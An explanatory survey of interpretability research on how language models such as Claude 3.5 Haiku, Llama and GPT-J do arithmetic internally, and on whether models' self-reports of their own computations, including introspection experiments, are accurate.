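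These examples make it unlikely that the model has memorised the answer to "36+59=". They also make it harder to call its method inhuman. The steps differ from those taught in school, but people also use one skill for prices, times and dates. It is still unknown how the model determines that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add.

### What circuit tracing misses

The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduces the MLP layers with an average error of 21.7 per cent, after scaling for the size of their outputs. Error nodes make up the difference, but they have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace a path back past one. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't tell from the graph what had led to the refusal.

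Attention is probably a bigger gap, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In one test, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that happened in the attention layers. Similarly, the addition graph doesn't explain how the position of the equals sign draws on the two numbers before it.

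The replacement model could also match the original's internal activity while using different mechanisms. The interventions guard against this because they change the original model, but they are a coarse test, since researchers usually change many features at once, try several ranges of layers, and use the range with the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

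Even the researchers' labels for features can be wrong. When they had looked only at sample texts, they thought a "6 plus 9" feature represented all sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 followed it. They found the mistake when they checked the feature against the grid of 10,000 problems. No such grid exists for most of what a model does, including the medical diagnosis that Lindsey and colleagues trace in the same paper. This makes addition one of the clearest cases among the prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight, which were about a quarter of those they tried.

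### Results from other models

Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models with public parameters, and users soon made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. In a joint review on the site by researchers from five organisations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that new implementations of the method reproduced many of the original findings. Most of that work used much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The review is also not a fully independent check, because some members of the original team took part in it.

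Circuit tracing only partly recovered a mechanism that researchers had already studied by other means. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire found features that favour later years, but the most influential one hardly depended on the starting year and could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790.

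Better evidence about addition comes from work that doesn't need learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced 10,000 sums through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer separates sums with that ending from all other sums. A neuron's score is the probability that its contribution is larger for a random sum with that ending than for a random sum without it. A useless neuron scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1, or 0 if its contribution is always smaller. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less.

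As a check, Arora and colleagues repeated the search for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which shouldn't matter in decimal addition, and found nothing much better than chance. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier than those for the last digit. The researchers suggest these neurons may be estimating the whole sum instead of computing its tens digit, which would fit the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

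*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, also reuses its addition circuit outside written sums. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the model's internal state that holds the sum in the month question and copied it into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the adding, and setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

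The copying experiment raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and occasionally 114 was the more likely of the two. This side effect resembles the predicted errors of ten, because the last two digits identify a number only within a range of one hundred, just as the last digit identifies it only within a range of ten. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because those sums are always small. The result shows that the last digits can be right while the size is wrong, though the model doesn't make this error in normal use.

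The lookup table is the least certain part of the account. In the joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that learned features can "shatter" a smooth internal structure into many separate pieces. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show only a collection of lookup features. The search by Arora and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they looked for neurons tied to the sum, not to particular pairs of digits. The argument that a network needs lookup features also doesn't apply directly to Llama, because its neurons can multiply two signals as well as add them.

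## Experiments on arithmetic in open-weight models

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation to check how it adds 36 and 59. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download Meta's Llama models, or the older GPT-J and Pythia, run sums through them and change their internal computation. Researchers who have done so describe how the models do arithmetic in two quite different ways, as a collection of rough rules and as a trigonometric calculation.

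The trigonometry first turned up in networks far smaller than any chatbot, which researchers had trained on arithmetic and nothing else.

### Small networks trained only on sums

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer network they had trained on modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, so eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock. The network represented each number as an angle and added by rotating.

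Imagine *T* numbers spaced evenly round a circle, so that the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. To add two numbers, we add their angles. A total of more than 360° passes the starting point and begins again, just as modular addition requires. The network works with each point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

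cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this method the "clock". They also found that some one-layer networks learn a variant, the "pizza", which averages the two points. The average of the points at 40° and 100° lies in the direction of 70°, half the angle needed, so the network then has to double it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, warn that if such small networks can solve the problem in more than one way, a large model may use several methods at once.

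Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. (All the models in these experiments are transformers, which are networks built from attention and MLP layers.) The network was trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems and then solved most new ones, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

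This network does carry, though not in the order taught in school. It writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out a carry before writing the answer digit for the column that produces it. For most digits it uses three attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. One head adds the two digits in the current column and ignores any carry. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry, totals exactly 9, or does neither. The third looks for a carry one column further right, which matters only if the column in between totals 9. These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways, and Quirke and Barez suggest, but have not proved, that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each. When they switched off the head for the current column, the loss on problems that need no carry rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Switching off either of the others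 raised it only to 0.08.

The network looks only two columns ahead, so it can solve 45 + 55 but is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each total 9.

### A bag of heuristics

A general language model has to fit facts, grammar and much else into the same parameters, so it might not learn as tidy a method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models do arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 - 68 =", whose answers fit into one token.

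The researchers located the circuit by activation patching. They ran a model on "226 - 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the network computed the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for any one operation.

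Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each of these neurons against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others were active for a particular remainder, for example when the first number was even, or for a pattern in the digits. Some were active only when the two numbers were identical, and some division neurons raised the scores of a small set of results. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the important neurons into one or more of these types. The labels are approximate, because they assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the problems that fit the rule.

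None of these rules alone gives the answer to 226 − 68, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. Real models use far more neurons, which add unequal amounts, but the correct answer gets the highest total in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same logic when it combines a rough size with a last digit.

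Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. We should expect a partial loss if many rules support each answer. In another test, they worked out which rules applied to each problem and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to irrelevant rules. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics had built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these had replaced an earlier method.

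The same account suggests that the model makes a different kind of mistake from a schoolchild who leaves out a step, such as carrying. No particular step seems to be missing in the model, but the right answer ends up with too low a score. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

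Given 42 + 20 − 15, a person would probably work out 62 first. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B similarly works out the first step at an earlier token and passes the result along. They stopped the tokens from exchanging information for roughly the first half of the layers, then let the numbers reach the last token in only two layers. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still gave 99.5 per cent of the answers that the full model got right. The earlier tokens therefore don't need to do any addition for these sums, although the last token could still work in two steps. The figure was lower for sums of two numbers, at 85 per cent, and for problems of the form A − B + C, at 31 per cent, though the full model got most of the latter wrong.

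### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how models represent numbers, then what individual neurons do with them. They gave GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

Two patterns stood out in the internal states for the numbers. One part of the state grew steadily with the size of the number, and other parts rose and fell in regular cycles. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the state for a number *a* as

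*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The brackets contain nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fitted to the model, maps these nine values to the thousands of values that make up the model's internal state.

The clock method can then add 36 and 59 on each circle separately. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° (the same place as 6) and 59 sits at 324° (the same place as 9). Their coordinates are about (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59). The first identity gives

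cos(216° + 324°) = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1,

and the second gives a sine of 0. The point with those coordinates is at 180°, the place for numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which is the place for 95.

To check whether a model uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the altered sum. They replaced the model's internal state for the new number with the helix fitted for the original number, then measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Substituting the real internal state for the original number raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose compression of the state to nine values by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect.

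In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model could solve 80 per cent of the problems with about 1 per cent of the neurons. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with combinations of simple waves and straight lines, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

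Kantamneni and Tegmark show a helix for each input number and another for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that adds the numbers. They suppose that the MLP layers do this using trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. So even for addition, the word "clock" describes the inputs and outputs better than it describes the calculation.

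### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues examined the calculation more closely in Llama 3.1 8B. Language models represent the months in a circle. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama seems to add 8 and 6 instead of turning half way round this circle, and to return to the circle only when it converts 14 to February. The researchers found the circle at the token for "August", but at the last token, where the model combines August with the six, they couldn't reliably find it until several layers after the combining had begun.

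Converting the sum to a month is a separate step that can fail by itself. The model often gets the month wrong for offsets longer than a year, such as twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary addition problems, it gave the correct sum (30 in the October example) in 63 per cent of cases.

The sum comes from layer 18, where neurons with the same period work together. For 6 + 8, the shorter periods give:

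- period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. Among numbers below 100, the longer periods of 20, 50 and 100 narrow the choice to 14. But all six periods divide 100, so 114 has the same six remainders as 14. This may explain the stray 114s in the copying experiments.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account by the same team, suggests that the circles with periods 2 and 5 make up for imprecision in the larger circles, even though the remainder for period 10 already determines the remainders for 2 and 5. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons in layer 18 that track whether the sum is odd or even. Probability moved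 from the correct month to the months just before and after it, as this explanation predicts.

The 28 neurons that do much of the adding are all in layer 18. When the researchers switched off the layer's other MLP neurons, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 95 to 86 per cent. The errors mostly involved two large numbers, so the 28 may be missing some neurons with long periods.

The team also tried to steer the answer by moving the sum to a new position on all the relevant circles at once. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and moving it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Across all the tasks, most of the probability moved to the intended answers. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than the model makes them, and Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". Changes of that size show that later layers can read a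 sum from the circles, but they are weaker evidence that those layers rely on the circles at their normal size. The experiments that copied natural internal states from one problem to another don't have this weakness.

All this comes from one model, and nobody has yet traced how it turns 14 into February.

### Rival accounts or one mechanism?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use one for addition. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia, so the disagreement can't be due to a difference in models.

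Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. For example, if a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about the remainder after division by 10, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Similarly, a neuron that follows a wave with a period of 100 could easily get the label "range", because the wave has one broad peak between 0 and 99.

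A count of labels supports this reading. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same scheme to addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, allowing several labels per neuron. On ordinary written sums, they counted 808 labels for digit patterns in the result and 596 for its remainder, but only 387 for its range. Digit patterns and remainders both repeat at regular intervals, as the trigonometric account requires. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on such periodic features, but consider these features only part of the mechanism.

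Researchers still disagree about how organised the neurons are. The word "bag" suggests separate rules that happen to support the same answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons fall into groups by period, and we can draw each neuron's contribution as an arrow on its group's circle. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the right remainder, even if no single arrow does. We would not expect unrelated rules to combine this way, so addition in Llama 3.1 8B is better described as a single mechanism whose parts look like heuristics when examined one at a time.

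The evidence that models use a bag of heuristics is stronger for operations other than addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark asked models to divide by 5 and round down, or to multiply by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose compression. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Nobody has found a clock algorithm for multiplication in these models.

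### Looking one digit ahead

These accounts cover answers that fit into one token. Some models, including Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2, split every number into single digits and write the hundreds before the tens and units. They therefore have the same problem with carries as Quirke and Barez's small network.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) reports that language models handle carries in addition by looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are, and the first digit of the answer must be 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. A model that looks only one column ahead has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

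Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible. When we add *k* numbers, the carry into a column is at most about 9*k*/10, rounded down, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units. It is 2 if the units carry 0 or 1, and 3 if they carry 2 or 3. The units total 21, so they carry 2, the tens carry 3, and the answer is 901.

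Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should give the right first digit 97.4 per cent of the time for two numbers and 87.8 per cent for four. They treat every possible column total as equally likely, which makes these figures a little too high. With two numbers made of random digits, the tens column has the ambiguous total of 9 in one sum out of ten, and a model that guesses correctly on half of those sums gets 95 per cent right overall. With four numbers, the tens column is ambiguous in three sums out of ten, which gives 85 per cent.

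Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right in 92.2 per cent of two-number sums, Mistral in 94.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B in 98.8 per cent. The researchers describe the rule as an upper bound on accuracy, but Gemma 2 9B exceeds it, so that model must sometimes use more than the next column. As the number of addends rises, first-digit accuracy falls roughly as the rule predicts, then drops below the prediction at eight or more addends.

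The pattern of errors is better evidence than these totals. When the tens digits didn't add up to 9, the three models were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time. When they did add up to 9 and the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155, accuracy fell to 77 per cent for Mistral and 68 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, but was still 94 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. When they added up to 9 with no carry, as in 256 + 142, accuracy was 71 per cent for Mistral and 80 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

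Some of the wrong answers are also unlike a child's mistakes. When a model wrongly starts its answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to write 391, which a child would also get by forgetting to carry from the units. But when it wrongly starts its answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tends to write 400. This sum involves no carrying, and a child who added one by mistake would write 408 or 498. The model seems to choose later digits that keep the total close to the correct answer.

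An intervention in Gemma 2 9B supports the claim about the next column. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but set the tens-digit neurons to their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

Llama 3 has the same difficulty at the boundary between tokens. It splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, so in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016 it has to write "223" before "016". The carry starts in the tens column and passes through a hundreds column whose digits add up to 9. Llama 3's accuracy on the last digit of the first token drops sharply on such sums. The 70-billion-parameter version behaves the same way. These models therefore do use carries when an answer spans more than one token, but they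 try to work out the carry into a token before writing the token to its right.

### Words, code and mistakes

If models have a general procedure for arithmetic, it should work whether a problem is written in numbers, words or code. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as written sums, word problems and Python code. Accuracy differed greatly between formats. The 8-billion-parameter model got 65 per cent of multiplications right in word problems, 75 per cent as written sums and 97 per cent in code.

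Many of the important neurons were nevertheless the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, between 100 and 500 shared neurons in each later layer were enough to keep most of the model's performance. When the model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

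Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures mostly come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from a different circuit. That may be true, but the repairs don't strongly support it. Many of these neurons promote particular results, and the right answer is the same in both runs, so the copying may have just supplied that answer. It also isn't clear that the shared neurons always do the same job. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons for addition received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and fewer than a quarter did for each of the other operations.

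*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared whole circuits in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". They used a noticeably different circuit to write the same expression out in words without calculating it. The arithmetic circuits also had little in common with those for grammar tasks, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet".

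Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. A person who works through the expression in steps has to know this. But the circuit for answering that question and the circuit for doing the arithmetic couldn't fully do each other's tasks. Because of this separation, the researchers suspect that models combine several terms at once instead of following the steps people use, though they did not trace the calculation itself.

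Researchers usually look for a circuit using problems that the model gets right, as Nikankin and colleagues did, so a score of 96 per cent doesn't show that the circuit explains the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked right and wrong answers separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. In their main test, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence in which Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone, and it has to name the recipient, Sara. With the rest of the network held at its average activity, four published or automatically found circuits each matched at least 97 per cent of the model's right answers, but only 11 to 42 per cent of its wrong ones.

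The question is still open for arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues studied subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model made only 56 mistakes in 1,000 test problems. They left out addition because it produced only seven. A circuit that always gave the right answer would match nearly all of the model's answers on such a test but reproduce none of its errors. This is a serious gap for a comparison with people, because errors are among the best evidence of the procedure behind an answer.

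### Which parts are alien?

These models mostly use ordinary mathematics. Goodfire points out that describing a number by several circles is a Fourier decomposition, a standard way of breaking a pattern into waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal notation has the same structure, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two repeat every hundred. They suggest that models use circles, as people use digits rather than slide rules, because reading a sum off a single continuous scale is less accurate. In tests on GPT-J, they found signs that adding with only the straight part of the helix would be much less reliable.

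One-digit lookahead is also fairly humanlike, since anyone who had to announce the first digit of a long sum before working out the rest would be tempted to glance at the next column and guess. Even the separation of arithmetic from grammar has a human parallel. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study of patients who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage but could still do arithmetic with nested brackets.

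The way the models organise the calculation is harder to recognise as human arithmetic. Someone using the school method applies one rule to one column at a time, and each step produces a digit of the answer. In the models, many neurons act in parallel on overlapping properties of the sum, and few of them would be much use alone. A person who had already found the last digit would have no reason to work out separately whether the sum was odd, but Llama's neurons do both. Llama 3.1 8B can also fail at a task closely related to one it can do, in a way that a person rarely would. It can turn the sum 14 into February, which amounts to subtracting 12, but Feucht and colleagues found that it fails when a prompt asks directly for remainders after division by 12.

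## What models say about their own calculations

A model can describe a calculation after giving the answer, or write out the steps first. Once Claude 3.5 Haiku has answered an addition problem, the calculation is finished, so anything it adds about its method is only a description. If it writes the steps first, later forward passes can use them, so the steps may be part of the calculation. We need different evidence to judge the two, even when the wording is identical.

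### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The model does have a feature for adding a 6 to a 9, so part of this explanation is close to the truth. But it got 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit, and neither involves a carry.

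The researchers think this happens because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, in which people usually describe the school method for a sum like this. It learns to add because training strengthens whatever internal steps make the right total more likely. Nothing in pretraining tests whether an explanation matches the steps behind an answer. Pretraining would even make an accurate account less likely, because hardly anyone writes "I estimated about 92 and worked out separately that it ends in 5". Human raters couldn't have corrected this in post-training unless they knew the model's real method.

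The false explanation is therefore better attributed to the model lacking a description of its own method than to lying. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5", which represent facts about the sum. To lie about its method, the model would also need to represent that it had combined an estimate with a last digit, and then say something else. The researchers report no sign of such a representation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because they traced the token "95" and not the words of the explanation. But the two learning routes are enough to explain the false statement without concealment.

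### What counts as introspection

People disagree about when a model's description of itself counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They think Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work. Claude similarly seems to imitate a person when it explains how it did a sum.

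Comșa and Shanahan's positive example of introspection involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. An older Gemini model, set to a low temperature, described its replies as consistent and not very creative, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it produced a garbled and inaccurate answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the replies, which in turn affected the estimate. However, anyone who read the replies could have made the same estimate.

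*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard that excludes such cases. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, as Comșa and Shanahan also require, but that influence can't pass through text the model has already written. The model must also recognise the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin with the ordinary words "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The statement would be correct, but the model wouldn't have recognised the state as its own until it had finished the sentence.

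Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 fails the first requirement, accuracy. Lindsey gives models' descriptions of their own calculations as an example of inaccurate self-reports.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether a model detects changes that researchers make to its internal activity. To find a pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same request about other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

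A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept and gave a coherent reply. It also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

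Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its successes. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

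Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model how it got an answer. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activity that preceded the word, the model tended to call the word intentional. So a model's explanation of what it wrote can draw on some of its earlier internal activity. This makes lack of access to that activity a less likely explanation for why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds.

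Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the injection trials show. Lindsey compared injected trials with normal ones, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual, without recognising a change to its own activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt said that the model was obsessed with a concept, but they did not change its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

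Singh and colleagues also point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal signal passed a threshold. Its reports of injections would often be right, even though it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They therefore require evidence beyond accuracy that the model represents something about its own representations.

Opus 4.1 also named the injected concept, which detecting an anomaly wouldn't by itself explain. But the detection and the naming might have separate causes. The model could output "yes" because something is unusual, and then name "bread" because the injection makes that word more likely. Other work on open models points in this direction. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026)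 describes another explanation that Lederman and Mahowald tested, in which a model whose activity has been shifted assigns the prompt a low probability. They found that this accounts for some of the behaviour, but not all.

The ability also depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 70B detected earlier injections with 75.2 per cent accuracy when given no background document, but 37.9 per cent when given one favourable to introspection. Background information had the opposite effect on Qwen 32B. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, whose internal activity is inaccessible outside Anthropic, so Opus 4.1 may be better at this than the models they used. Even so, noticing the concept "bread" is much easier than describing how several groups of features combined to produce the answer 95.

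### Training a model to describe itself

If models misdescribe their calculations because nothing in training rewards accuracy, rewarding it should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using three kinds of question that experiments can answer. They asked models what kind of text activates a given feature, how replacing part of the internal activity would change the output, and how removing part of the prompt would change it.

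For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers replace some of its internal activity with activity from when it processes "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes, perhaps to "Italy". They then train a copy of the model to predict the result from the prompt, the location of the change and the inserted activity. The trained copy of Qwen3 8B described the result exactly right in 64.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 54.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same questions about Qwen, and 5.0 per cent for Qwen without this training.

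The gap was larger for changes to the prompt. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether Qwen's answer would change without it. They chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. After training, Qwen described the effect correctly in 83.4 per cent of cases, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama.

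Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access", meaning that a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. This is a weaker requirement than Lindsey's. The explainer is a retrained copy, and in two of the tasks the researchers give it the internal activity as an extra input, so it doesn't have to notice anything about its own ongoing computation. Closely related models can also do just as well. A judge gave Llama 3.1 8B 76.2 out of 100 for descriptions of its own features, but gave the slightly older Llama 3 8B 77.0 for describing the same features. The researchers suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' internal activity is, so at least part of the advantage may come from this similarity rather than from introspection.

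The results nevertheless support the idea that explaining and calculating are separate skills. Qwen's answers about hints were poor at first, and a modest amount of feedback greatly improved them. However, none of the tasks involves arithmetic. Training a model to describe its addition correctly would require many accurate descriptions of its circuits, and researchers have produced such descriptions for only a few prompts.

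### Predicting one's own answers

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, count something else as introspection. The π stands for a model's policy, the function that gives the probability of each possible next word. They call a model introspective if it can directly predict some property of its own outputs, without writing out any reasoning. Their four tasks are:

- to predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own reply to a prompt
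- to predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- to pick out which of five similar questions produced one of its replies
- to guess a secret word from indirect clues that another copy of the model wrote

Scores on the first task ranged from 38.2 to 60.4 per cent. Nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on the clues, so that task hardly distinguishes between them. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions also matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate choices did, so the predictions weren't just a first reaction.

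A model can learn to predict its own outputs without being trained to do so. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. When they later asked what its first word would be, it answered correctly more often than before, although they had never trained it on that question.

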